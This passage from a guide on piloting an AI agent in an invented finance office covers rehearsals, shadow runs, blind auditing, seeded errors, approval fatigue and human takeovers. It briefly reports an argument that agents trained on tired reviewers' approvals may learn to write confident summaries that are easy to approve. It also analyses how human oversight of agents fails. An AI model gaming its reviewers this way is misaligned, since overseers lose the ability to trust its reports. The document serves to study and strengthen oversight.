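A facilitator runs the rehearsal and can stop it. A second person records what happens and when, and a third plays the outsiders. Everyone else does their own job. If the facilitator has to help somebody find a screen, the observer should record it, because nobody will be there to help on an ordinary working day. The office should also write down its own conditions for not holding a rehearsal, such as fewer than four clerks at work or a large real payment due that day. It can tell staff that rehearsals will take place this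 month without giving the dates.

The debriefing should follow immediately and last at least as long as the rehearsal. The facilitator asks the participants what they saw, what they expected the agent or their colleagues to do, and what they had to work around. The observer then raises anything the participants missed. It helps to ask what would have happened with a real invoice, because people who improvised successfully may not realise they found a fault.

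Each fault goes into a log with an owner, a deadline and a date for testing the repair. The New York hospital scored each fault's frequency and severity from 1 to 4, multiplied the two scores and treated anything above 8 as high risk. This method is quick, but it can leave the most severe faults out of the high-risk group, which is a problem for payments. A fault with a severity of 4 and a frequency of 2, for example, scores only 8. The hospital partly made up for this by dealing with every fault and correcting four urgent ones immediately. The finance office should apply the rule already in its plan, that no live work starts until it has corrected every known fault that could cause a severe error, whatever the fault's score.

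Finally, the office repeats the rehearsal after the repair. A new rule may look fine in the log and still fail because nobody has told the clerk who works on Fridays about it.

### Five rehearsals for the invented finance office

The invented office could use these five scenarios:

| Staged event | Who takes part | What the observer records | Latent fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible wrong payment.** The agent prepares a payment for goods that really arrived, but to a bank account taken from a recent email | A clerk, the approving manager, and a facilitator playing the supplier | Whether anyone compares the account with the supplier's record; which phone number they use to check it | The approval screen hides the account number, or the only phone number it shows comes from the same email |
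| **Approval request at shift change.** At 12:55 the agent asks a clerk to approve an urgent payment; she goes home at 1:00 | The departing clerk, her replacement, and the manager | What the first clerk tells the second; when somebody opens the request | The software sends requests to a named person, so the replacement cannot see them |
| **Sudden agent outage.** The agent stops on the last working day of the month, with 60 invoices partly processed | All clerks on duty, the accounts supervisor, and a computer technician | How long it takes anyone to notice; how clerks work out what the agent had finished | Unfinished invoices look untouched, so clerks pay some twice; their access to the old entry screen has expired |
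| **Customer complaint that nobody owns.** A customer's order is late because the agent held a payment and the supplier stopped delivering | A sales assistant, a warehouse worker, a clerk, and a facilitator playing the customer | How often staff pass the complaint on; whether anyone traces it to the payment; who replies | Nobody outside finance knows that the agent can hold payments, and nobody has the job of explaining why it did |
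| **Order to stop and undo.** The agent has misread a supplier's new invoice format 40 times, and 12 of the payments have already gone to the simulated bank | The supervisor's deputy, two clerks, a technician, and a facilitator playing the bank | How long it takes to stop the agent; what still goes out afterwards; whether staff can list everything it did | The stop button blocks new invoices but lets queued payments leave; only the absent supervisor can ask the bank to return money |

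The wrong payment has to be plausible, with the supplier, goods and amount all matching the order and only the bank account wrong. If the clerk approves it, the facilitator should let the rehearsal continue to see whether the manager or a later check stops it. One clerk catching the mistake is little evidence of how often clerks would do so, but the rehearsal can show whether the screen and the rules give them a fair chance of noticing it.

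The shift-change rehearsal should take place at the real handover, when one clerk is getting ready to leave and the other has not logged in yet. In the New York rehearsals, the handover of leadership from the ward staff to the arriving team often went badly. If the request reaches the second clerk only because the first remembered to mention it, the office should log a fault even if the payment was on time.

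Once staff have managed the simple outage, the office could repeat the drill with the technician on leave, or with the internet down as well, since the instructions for working without the agent may be on a website. The clerks should process several of the unfinished invoices by hand, because the office may find that nobody remembers how to follow its manual procedure. The office should separately measure how quickly and accurately clerks can take over in general.

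A complaint rehearsal with only finance staff would miss most of what happens, because the customer phones sales, sales blames the warehouse, and the warehouse blames the supplier. Each answer may be reasonable, but the facilitator should keep calling until somebody promises a reply by a particular time, and then check whether it arrives.

The fifth rehearsal tests rollback, which means returning to the earlier way of working and undoing what the agent did. It should begin while the supervisor is unavailable, because the plan relies on her deputy. The office should be as suspicious of the stop button as of the "Code Blue" buttons in New York, and should press it to find out what it does. Staff also need to list the actions they cannot reverse, such as sending an email that a supplier then reads or paying money that the recipient then spends. The office should require approval before the agent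 takes any of these actions.

### Could simulated employees take part instead?

Rehearsals take staff away from their work, and an office can try only a few arrangements before everyone tires of rehearsing. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, propose simulating the employees. A language model would play each consenting employee, using personnel records, psychological questionnaire results and, where the organisation chooses, data such as calendars. The simulated employees would go through a series of workdays as a new AI tool was introduced, and managers could survey or interview them about it.

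The main argument for using simulated employees is that a company could try several plans for introducing an AI tool on the same workforce before choosing one. With real staff, it can normally try only one plan on a given group, and then wait months for the results. Experiments that assign different plans to different teams are expensive, so mainly large companies run them. Vaid and Whillans also cite studies in which language models reproduced people's survey answers and their choices in economic games.

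Those results do not establish that a model can predict how a particular clerk will treat an agent's requests in March. Vaid and Whillans mention their experience of "developing and empirically validating" such a platform, but they report no results from it. They say validation would require the simulated employees' states of mind to match those of real staff in their average level, how much they vary, how they correlate and how gradually they change. The simulation should also reproduce the known effects of past changes in organisations. Until somebody publishes such tests, the finance office has little reason to rely on the forecasts.

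Even an accurate simulation of people's attitudes could miss many of the faults that rehearsals find. In New York, the breathing tubes were missing from the trolley, although the signed list included them. A simulation built from the hospital's records would probably have put the tubes on the trolley, so the simulated team would have had no trouble. The finance office's records likewise describe a button that stops the agent, but somebody has to press the real button to find out whether it works.

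Vaid and Whillans present simulation as a stage before real pilots, and the final decision would still depend on the pilots' results. Once simulation has been validated, the finance office might reasonably use it to choose which department should get the agent first. The office could also have a language model play the angry customer in the fourth rehearsal. This requires much less confidence in the model because the office is studying how its real staff respond.

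Simulating named employees also carries risks that a rehearsal with manikins or fake invoices does not. Vaid and Whillans want employers to obtain and renew consent, and to keep the results out of performance reviews through the system's design rather than a written policy. They warn that people who consent may trust management more than their colleagues do, so a plan that suits the simulated staff may fail with the rest. They would also let employees see the forecasts, grouped by role, team structure and vulnerability, though in an office with six clerks this grouping would hide very little about any one of them.

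## Running the agent alongside the existing process without letting it act

A rehearsal covers only the cases somebody thought to stage. In a shadow run, the agent in the hypothetical finance office processes every real invoice for several weeks while the clerks keep paying suppliers as before. The office then has two decisions on each invoice, one from the agent and one from a clerk, and acts only on the clerk's.

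### Setting up the run

The agent should receive a copy of each invoice when a clerk does, along with the order, delivery record and supplier details as they stand at that moment. If it opens the payment system an hour after the clerk has paid, it may find the payment and reject the invoice as a duplicate. It may also find a correction the clerk has made and so avoid a mistake it would otherwise have made. The office can avoid both problems by saving a snapshot of the records for each invoice and letting the agent read only that.

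The office then blocks every outward action, including payments, emails, changes to supplier records and approval requests to managers. It should withhold the permissions rather than tell the agent not to use them, because an agent can misread an instruction. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* describes the same aim for hospital laboratories, where a silent run should not influence important decisions or alter clinical state. The agent also needs its own copy of the shared inbox, because if it opens an email in the original, the message may stop appearing as unread and a clerk may overlook it. Before the run starts, a technician should try each blocked action from the agent's account, beginning with a payment of one penny to the office itself, and confirm that each one fails.

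Nobody who handles invoices should see the agent's answers during the run, and neither should a supervisor who might hint at them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a children's hospital in Toronto did this by having the clinical team treat patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the AI model's predictions. The finance office's clerks will still know about the trial and may take more care than usual. The office can check for this by comparing their accuracy during the run with the 95% it measured beforehand.

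For each invoice, the office records the supplier, amount, bank account, budget and payment date that the agent chose, or its reason for holding the payment. It records the same details for the clerk. It also needs the agent's trajectory, because the agent can arrive at a correct payment by doing something it shouldn't, such as opening another supplier's confidential contract. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to keep trajectories at least until the rollout is over, and to index them by task, date and outcome.

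Since an agent can give different answers to the same input, the office might run 50 of the invoices three times each to see how often the answer changes. As Chatrath and colleagues point out, repeated runs of one case are not new cases, so this would still be a test on 50 invoices.

### Judging the disagreements

When the agent and a clerk reach different decisions, a third person has to decide which was right. The invented office's plan gives this job to an internal auditor. Clerks make mistakes too, so if the office treated their decisions as the correct answers, it would record a mistake by the agent whenever the agent was right and the clerk was wrong.

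The auditor should not know which decision came from the agent and which from the clerk, because she might favour her colleagues or the expensive new software. For each invoice, the technician tosses a coin to decide which decision is labelled A and which B, then puts both into the same layout. Free-text comments need particular care, because an agent that writes in full sentences is easy to recognise beside a clerk who writes "short delivery, rang Dave".

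The auditor works out her own answer from the order, the delivery record and the contract before she looks at A or B. She then picks one of five verdicts: A is right, B is right, both are acceptable, both are wrong, or it is too early to tell. "Both are acceptable" is needed because, as Huo and colleagues explain, an agent's task often has several equally good results. For example, a desk lamp might reasonably belong in either the furniture or the equipment budget.

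She also notes how serious each mistake is and what caused it. Eighty wrong answers could come from 80 separate misreadings or from two faulty rules that the agent applied 40 times each, and the office could probably fix the two rules much faster.

A second person should independently judge a sample to show how much the verdicts depend on the auditor. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues did this in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), during a silent run of an agent that reads cancer patients' notes. Two people labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely, then one of them labelled the other 782 alone. The study was not blind, however, so the agent's findings could have influenced the labels.

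### One week in the invented office

In one week of the shadow run, the agent and the clerks agree on 880 of the 1,000 invoices and disagree on 120. The auditor finds that the agent was wrong in 80 of the disagreements and the clerk in 30, and that both answers were acceptable in the other 10. She also checks a random 100 of the 880 agreements and finds two in which the agent and the clerk were both wrong.

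Two in 100 is 2%, and 2% of 880 is about 18 invoices. Adding these to the mistakes among the disagreements gives each side's total:

| Group of invoices | Number | Agent wrong | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, agent wrong | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Disagreed, clerk wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Disagreed, both acceptable | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed | 880 | about 18 | about 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 98 | about 48 |
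| Accuracy | | about 90% | about 95% |

If the office had not checked a sample of the cases where the agent and the clerks agreed, it would have counted only 80 mistakes by the agent and 30 by the clerks, and put their accuracy at 92% and 97%. If it had treated the clerks' decisions as correct, it would have scored the agent at 88% and the clerks at 100%.

The agent and a clerk can make the same mistake for the same reason, such as relying on a supplier record that nobody has updated since the supplier changed banks. If the office configured the agent using the clerks' past decisions, the agent may also repeat their habitual mistakes, which makes agreement between them even weaker evidence that a decision is correct.

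The estimate is rough because the sample is small. Both were wrong in two of the 100 agreements sampled, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of all agreements in which both were wrong runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The agent's accuracy that week could therefore be between 86% and 92%, and the clerks' between 91% and 97%. The gap of five percentage points between them is more certain. Shared mistakes count equally against both, so the gap depends only on the disagreements, where the agent made 50 more mistakes than the clerks.

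If each of the 220 invoices takes ten minutes to check, the auditor needs about 37 hours, which is most of her week. In later weeks she could judge every disagreement about who should receive the money, since those are the most dangerous, and a random half of the other disagreements. The office would then double the number of mistakes found in that half to estimate the total among those other disagreements.

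### Choosing the length

According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts. For example, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted on admission how long each child would stay. The hospital ran it silently on 1,052 admissions over six months and compared its predictions with the actual stays month by month.

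The finance office also has to wait to find out whether some invoices were paid correctly, because an underpaid supplier may not complain for a month. The auditor should keep doubtful invoices from the last week open for at least a month, even though the agent has stopped processing new ones.

The run should also be long enough to include difficult situations, such as month-end, because a run held only in quiet weeks would make the agent look better than it is. Seven weeks from the middle of a month would cover two month-ends. If the first exposes a fault, the office can fix it and use the second to test the fix.

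Rare cases are harder to catch. Suppose one kind of foreign tax invoice arrives at random, on average once every four weeks. The chance of seeing none is 37% in a four-week run, 17% in seven weeks and 5% in twelve. Extending the run for one kind of invoice is rarely worthwhile, so the office could give the agent several old ones, with the records as they stood when each arrived. The agent also needs old cases, with their records, from the end of the financial year, which the plan already lists as a gap.

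Staff changes can affect the trial even though the staff never see the agent's answers, because their habits affect the records it reads. A new warehouse worker may enter a partial delivery as complete, or a temporary clerk may spell suppliers' names differently. The clerks' accuracy may also fall when two of them are on holiday, which would make the agent look better by comparison. The run should include at least one such week, and the office should report each week's results separately.

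### Silent trials in medicine

Kwong and colleagues give the clearest example of what a test on old data can miss. Their model examines ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original images, it had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so chance would give 0.50. In the silent trial, on new patients between August and December 2020, the model classified every kidney as obstructed and scored 0.50.

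The team first suspected that the score was low because the patients were different. They were younger than the original group, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model raised the score to 0.85.

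That figure is somewhat inflated, because the team had used the same patients to find the fix. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 202 new patients, where it scored 0.91. Even then, it would have wrongly flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys, partly because the team had set its threshold to miss as few obstructed ones as possible. A finance office could have a similar problem with file formats if its archive contains neat PDFs but suppliers now send phone photos.

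The agent that Gallifant and colleagues tested is more like the one in the finance office, because it divides its task into several steps and uses a language model for each. It searches clinical notes for six side effects of a type of cancer drug. On old notes, its F1 score for detecting current side effects was 0.92. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. During three months of silent use on 884 new notes, the agent scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

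The two results are not directly comparable, because the lower scores also cover whether clinicians blamed the drug and how certain they were. But the agent had scored at least 0.92 on each of those questions for current side effects in the old notes, so its performance probably fell. Gallifant and colleagues suggest this was because the new notes used different templates and described a wider range of patients, though they did not test this explanation separately.

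Such declines appear to be common. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of 18 studies, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found that good results on old data frequently did not last when researchers tested a model on new patients or in other hospitals. In at least one exception, a 2023 study by Schinkel and colleagues, a model remained stable even though the clinical setting changed. The studies differ too much to give a typical size for the decline, and many concern medical imaging. They are a good reason to hold a shadow run, but the finance office cannot use them to predict how much worse its own agent will do on live invoices.

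El Arab and colleagues also describe cases where the average score barely changed even though the patients or the data had shifted in ways that mattered. The finance office should therefore break its results down by type of invoice and supplier as well as by week. Adelaide University reports that some silent trials relied on technical scores that were not clinically useful. The finance office likewise needs measures that its clerks and managers can use, and a manager will learn more from the number of suppliers the agent would have paid twice than from an F1 score.

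### How people respond

A shadow run can measure some of the work an agent would create for people. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that a silent deployment can estimate how many alerts a model would produce. Similarly, the finance office can count the approval requests the agent would have sent to each manager. If one manager would have received 60 on a Monday morning, the office has found a problem without bothering her, although it cannot learn whether she would have read them.

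The office also cannot tell from the agent's 90% accuracy whether it will reach its pass mark of 95%, which applies after the clerks' decisions. If the clerks approve everything the agent prepares, the office will get 90% of invoices right. If they correct all 80 mistakes they avoided when working alone, and leave the agent's correct answers unchanged, only the 18 shared mistakes will remain and accuracy will be about 98%. More weeks of shadow running would not show which figure is closer to the accuracy the office will get.

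Gallifant and colleagues needed a separate randomised study to find out how people worked with their agent. Seventeen staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the agent's suggestions and some without. The suggestions reduced the median time per note from about seven minutes to four, and the staff agreed with one another much more often. However, the study could not show whether this agreement reflected better consistency or a tendency to accept whatever the agent suggested.

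Surveying people does not fill the gap. Kwong and colleagues gave families a questionnaire during the silent trial, and 68% of the 44 who answered supported the use of AI in their care. The answers helped the hospital decide what to explain to families, but the respondents had not yet seen the model affect a decision about their child.

### When the recorded path stops being valid

A shadow run is also limited because the agent's actions have no consequences, so the agent's record may stop resembling what would have happened if it had been allowed to act. Whether this matters depends on when a person would step in.

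Reviewing the agent's work only after it has finished leaves the record of its run intact. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, the agent answers a question about a patient's record, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan, and states how confident it is. After the agent has answered, a rule determines whether to accept the answer or send it to a clinician, so an evaluator can test a stricter rule on the same saved runs.

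If a person corrects the agent or takes over halfway through, the rest of a saved run becomes invalid. Stepping in may improve the result, but it can also lengthen the task or create more work for the person.

The agent's own actions cause the same difficulty. Suppose the agent tries to email the invented office's supplier, which billed for 120 chairs instead of 100, to ask for a corrected invoice. The shadow run blocks the email, so the supplier never replies. Meanwhile, the clerk telephones and persuades the supplier to deliver the missing 20 chairs. The next day's records show 120 chairs and an invoice that now looks correct. If the agent continues from those records, it is working on a situation that the clerk created. Its own email might have led to a new invoice, an argument or no answer.

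The simplest solution is to stop the agent's run at the first blocked action that would have changed what came next. The auditor can still judge whether emailing the supplier was sensible and whether the message was accurate, but not how the agent would have handled the reply.

The office can also restart the agent from the real records each time the clerk completes a step, and judge only its next action. This gives the office more evidence, but the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes. If an invoice needs five steps and the agent takes each one correctly 97% of the time, it will complete only about 86% of such invoices without a mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. The true figure may be lower, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

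The office could also have a person or a language model write the supplier's reply. Everything after that reply is a rehearsal, and the office should keep its results separate from those from real invoices. Another option is to use statistical methods to estimate from past records what would have happened under different decisions. *AI as an intervention* recommends "causal off-policy evaluation", a method of this kind, alongside silent trials as a way to assess medical AI before expensive experiments. These methods need enough past cases in which somebody took the action in question, and an office that has always telephoned its suppliers has no records of what happens when it emails them.

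The finance office should therefore report two sets of results. For invoices the agent could finish without contacting anyone, the shadow run shows how accurately it prepared the payment. For the others, it shows only whether the agent's first outward action was reasonable. If 150 of the week's 1,000 invoices required a question to a supplier or manager, the overall 90% accuracy would cover completed work on 850 invoices and only the first steps on the other 150.

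## Testing whether people notice the agent's mistakes and can take over

After the shadow run, the invented finance office could still meet or miss its 95% pass mark, depending on how many of the agent's mistakes the clerks catch. The office therefore has to measure how well the clerks check the agent's work. It also has to measure whether they can do the work themselves when the agent stops.

### Why people miss mistakes

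Automation bias often arises because an agent's output looks like finished work and comes with a sensible explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. When one participant used it to order food, the agent's log recorded that three items had been added to the basket. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

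In a second study, 12 people used different kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. When an answer was wrong, they noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of what the task required. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks were not balanced across the summaries, so some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the tasks were.

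Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention of somebody watching for an event that rarely happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments by Mackworth (1950) showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Employers often try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Having the clerk initial each invoice would probably have the same weakness.

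Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests for approval that they stop reading them. Nearly every request is harmless, so clicking "yes" soon becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

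Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Even so, an office that relies on approvals should treat the 13.6% figure as a serious warning.

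People also lose situation awareness when they supervise, because someone doing a task picks up information along the way that a supervisor has to look for. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with websites that use manipulative designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent was taking and noticed less of the rest of the page, so they sometimes avoided a manipulative design without seeing it. The finance office could likewise get good results for a while even though its clerks no longer know what is happening.

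To counter automation bias, clerks need a screen that shows the evidence next to the agent's answer. They need shorter spells of checking to stay vigilant, and fewer approval requests to reduce approval fatigue. Those who have lost track of the work probably need to do some of it themselves.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the office places among the agent's outputs to test whether reviewers catch it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this method in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and call such items "canaries". The hit rate is the share of wrong payments that the clerks reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct payments that they reject. The office needs both figures because a clerk could get a perfect hit rate by rejecting every payment, which would make the review useless.

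Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 payments, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The clerks correct every mistake they catch, but any good payment they reject goes out late and therefore counts as wrong:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Mistakes missed | Good payments rejected | Invoices handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 60% | 1% | 40 | 9 | 95.1% |
| 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 91.5% |
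| 90% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 90.0% |

Clerks who catch 90% of mistakes but reject 10% of good payments do no better overall than clerks who approve everything. They would still prevent more payments to the wrong account, which would help the office stay within its limit on severe errors.

The shadow run is the best source of seeded errors because it shows which mistakes this agent actually makes. The technician can copy some of these mistakes onto new invoices with different numbers and dates. The auditor keeps the list of seeded errors and checks a sample of the payments that clerks rejected, since otherwise nobody would discover the false alarms.

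A seeded error cannot do harm in a rehearsal, but in a supervised live run the payment software must refuse the seeded payment even if the clerk approves it. The technician should test this block beforehand. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command existed only as text on the tester's screen, so approving it did nothing. The office should also tell the clerk about the seeded error as soon as she has decided, before she telephones a real supplier about it.

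Seeded errors can show whether people notice an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the fault. In the last two it passed the check but contained a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. Although the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions, participants fixed just 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

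The hit rate varied between tasks, from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. An office could therefore raise or lower its overall rate by choosing easier or harder errors. It should report the rate separately for each type of error, such as a wrong bank account, a duplicate invoice or a wrong budget.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far participants got with each silent defect. Participants did more than run the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect. They recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more without this kind of targeted check. In one task, the agent was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but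 rerunning the supplied example might not.

The finance office can record similar stages. For a seeded payment to the wrong account, the observer notes whether the clerk opened the supplier's record, compared the account numbers, noticed the difference and knew what to do. A clerk who never opened the record may be short of time, while one who saw the difference and approved the payment anyway may not know that fraudsters change account numbers.

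Asking clerks how confident they are is a poor substitute for this test. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a silent defect. After seeing their results for the first three tasks, they were hardly less confident in the next three.

### Review times and approval rates

Seeded errors take effort to prepare, but the office can automatically record how long each clerk has a request open and how much there was to read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two warning signs: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. In her first week, for example, a clerk might spend 20 seconds on a two-line invoice and three minutes on a 40-line one. If she spends 15 seconds on each by the sixth week, she is no longer comparing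 the 40 lines with the order.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of this difference may be time spent fixing the defect. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught it (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke counts and cursor distance did not distinguish success from failure. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably do so either, so the office has no reason to buy sensors.

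The office plans to use review time only as a diagnostic measure, because a clerk may recognise a regular invoice at a glance or leave a request open while she makes tea. Review times can still help the office decide where to place more seeded errors.

The office can also ask clerks at the end of each batch how thoroughly they checked. In the programming study, when participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run more tests, but a higher rating than another person's did not mean that they had checked more than that person. The office should therefore compare each clerk's answers only with her own earlier ones.

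Approval rates are useful only when tracked over several weeks and compared with the agent's actual accuracy. Suppose clerks approve 89% of payments in the first week of the supervised live run and 98% in the eighth. If the auditor's checks show that the agent is now right 97% of the time, the clerks may be approving more because the agent has improved. But if it is still right only 90% of the time, they are approving at least eight wrong payments for every hundred they review.

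Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The figures are not directly comparable, because users may reject a plan after changing their minds. Still, they suggest that people who approve small requests with little scrutiny can be quite critical of a larger proposal. The finance office could test whether clerks catch more seeded errors when the agent sends one request for all of a supplier's invoices that week instead of 15 separate ones.

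The office should also count the ways clerks avoid the agent's permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the software not to ask again about a broad type of command. In an office, the equivalent might be using a button that approves everything on the page, or a manager's password written on a sticky note.

### Do people get worse at supervising?

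Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators used to control the process by hand.

Bainbridge argues that operators need to be more skilled than average when they take over, because something unusual is usually going on. But automation gives them less practice, so their skills decay and they find it harder to recall what they know. An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have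 to intervene.

She also feared that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual work, and that later operators would never acquire them. The six clerks in the invented office have years of practice with invoices. A clerk who joins after the agent is introduced won't have that practice, and may be on duty when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and they argue that long use of AI weakens all three. They add that approvals may become training data. If developers train agents to win the approval of tired reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

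Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

Others think better explanations and records will solve the problem. Supporters of testing partly agree, but say that people rarely read every detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display can stop people getting tired over a long shift. Still others think oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Supporters of testing reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that training on approvals from people who have stopped paying attention is unlikely to produce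 it.

This is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older automation or other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it does not show how quickly a clerk's judgement would decline. The evidence on whether people adapt to agents is mixed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's supervision of the company's programming agent changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure is over 40%, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from starting to stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that experienced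 users do not intervene much more often.

The figures cannot show who is right, because Anthropic did not measure how many mistakes the agent made without users interrupting it. People also interrupt for other reasons, such as when the agent is slow. Users who reach 750 sessions within a few months are probably unusual, and may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. Programming skill did seem to matter. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. The results suggest that the finance office should care more about keeping its clerks good at invoices than about making them expert users of the agent.

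### Unannounced takeovers

In a takeover, a person resumes a task that the agent has begun. The office can test this by stopping the agent without warning and measuring what happens. As with the rehearsals, clerks should know which month the test will take place, but not which day.

On an ordinary Tuesday at 10:40, the technician pauses the agent while it is processing 12 of one clerk's invoices. The observer records when the clerk notices the pause, when she can correctly say which steps the agent has finished, when she takes her first correct action, and when she completes the last invoice. The auditor scores each invoice as in the shadow run, and also looks for duplicate payments and invoices the clerk forgot. The software holds all 12 payments until the auditor has checked them.

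For comparison, the office should have the same clerk process 12 similar invoices from the beginning without the agent. Suppose this takes her 80 minutes, while the takeover took 110 because she had to work out what the agent had done. The office could then tell clerks to cancel the agent's unfinished work and start again. It should first check that cancelling removes any payment the agent has queued.

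Some of the 12 invoices should be difficult. An agent is more likely to stop on a disputed invoice or a foreign tax form than on a routine bill for paper, and Bainbridge's argument is about these harder cases. The test should also include the newest clerk. Repeating it with similar invoices after three months would show whether people are getting slower or less accurate.

The time a clerk needs to understand the situation also limits what the office can safely expect of her. If she needs 25 minutes and the bank collects payments at noon, she is unlikely to manage a takeover at 11:50. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. It usually is in this office, because most invoices can wait a day. The software could therefore automatically hold the agent's unfinished payments for the clerk to handle in the afternoon.

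If the scores fall over time, clerks need practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend regular work without AI. In the invented office, each clerk could process one morning's invoices a week by hand. This takes up some of the time the agent saves, so the office should count that time when deciding whether the agent is worthwhile.

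### Interviews about what the agent was doing

A clerk can catch every seeded error and finish a takeover quickly but still misunderstand how the agent works. To check, the office asks her soon after a batch to explain how the agent handled two or three particular invoices, then compares her answers with the record of what the agent did.

Good questions for staff are specific, such as where the agent got a particular bank account number, what it compared the amount with, and what it would have done if the delivery record had been missing. A clerk may believe that the agent checks each account number against the supplier's record, when it actually copies the number from the invoice. She would then have a sensible reason not to check it herself, and training her to concentrate better would not help.

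Dissanayake and colleagues found misunderstandings of this kind in their interviews. One participant had run the tests and assumed from a pass that the solution was correct. Another had also used the tests, but noticed that the supplied example never checked whether the program treated capital and small letters alike. When this participant tried it, the program failed.

The office can add a short questionnaire to make answers comparable between weeks. *Operator Performance Metrics for Control Room Modernization* (Boring, Joe and colleagues, 2015), a guide for nuclear plants, includes only measures that a plant could readily collect, among them a rating scale for situation awareness and the NASA Task Load Index, which rates workload. Such ratings show how clerks feel about the work, but a clerk who has lost track of the work may not realise it, so the comparison with the trajectory matters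 more.

### Comparing two approval screens

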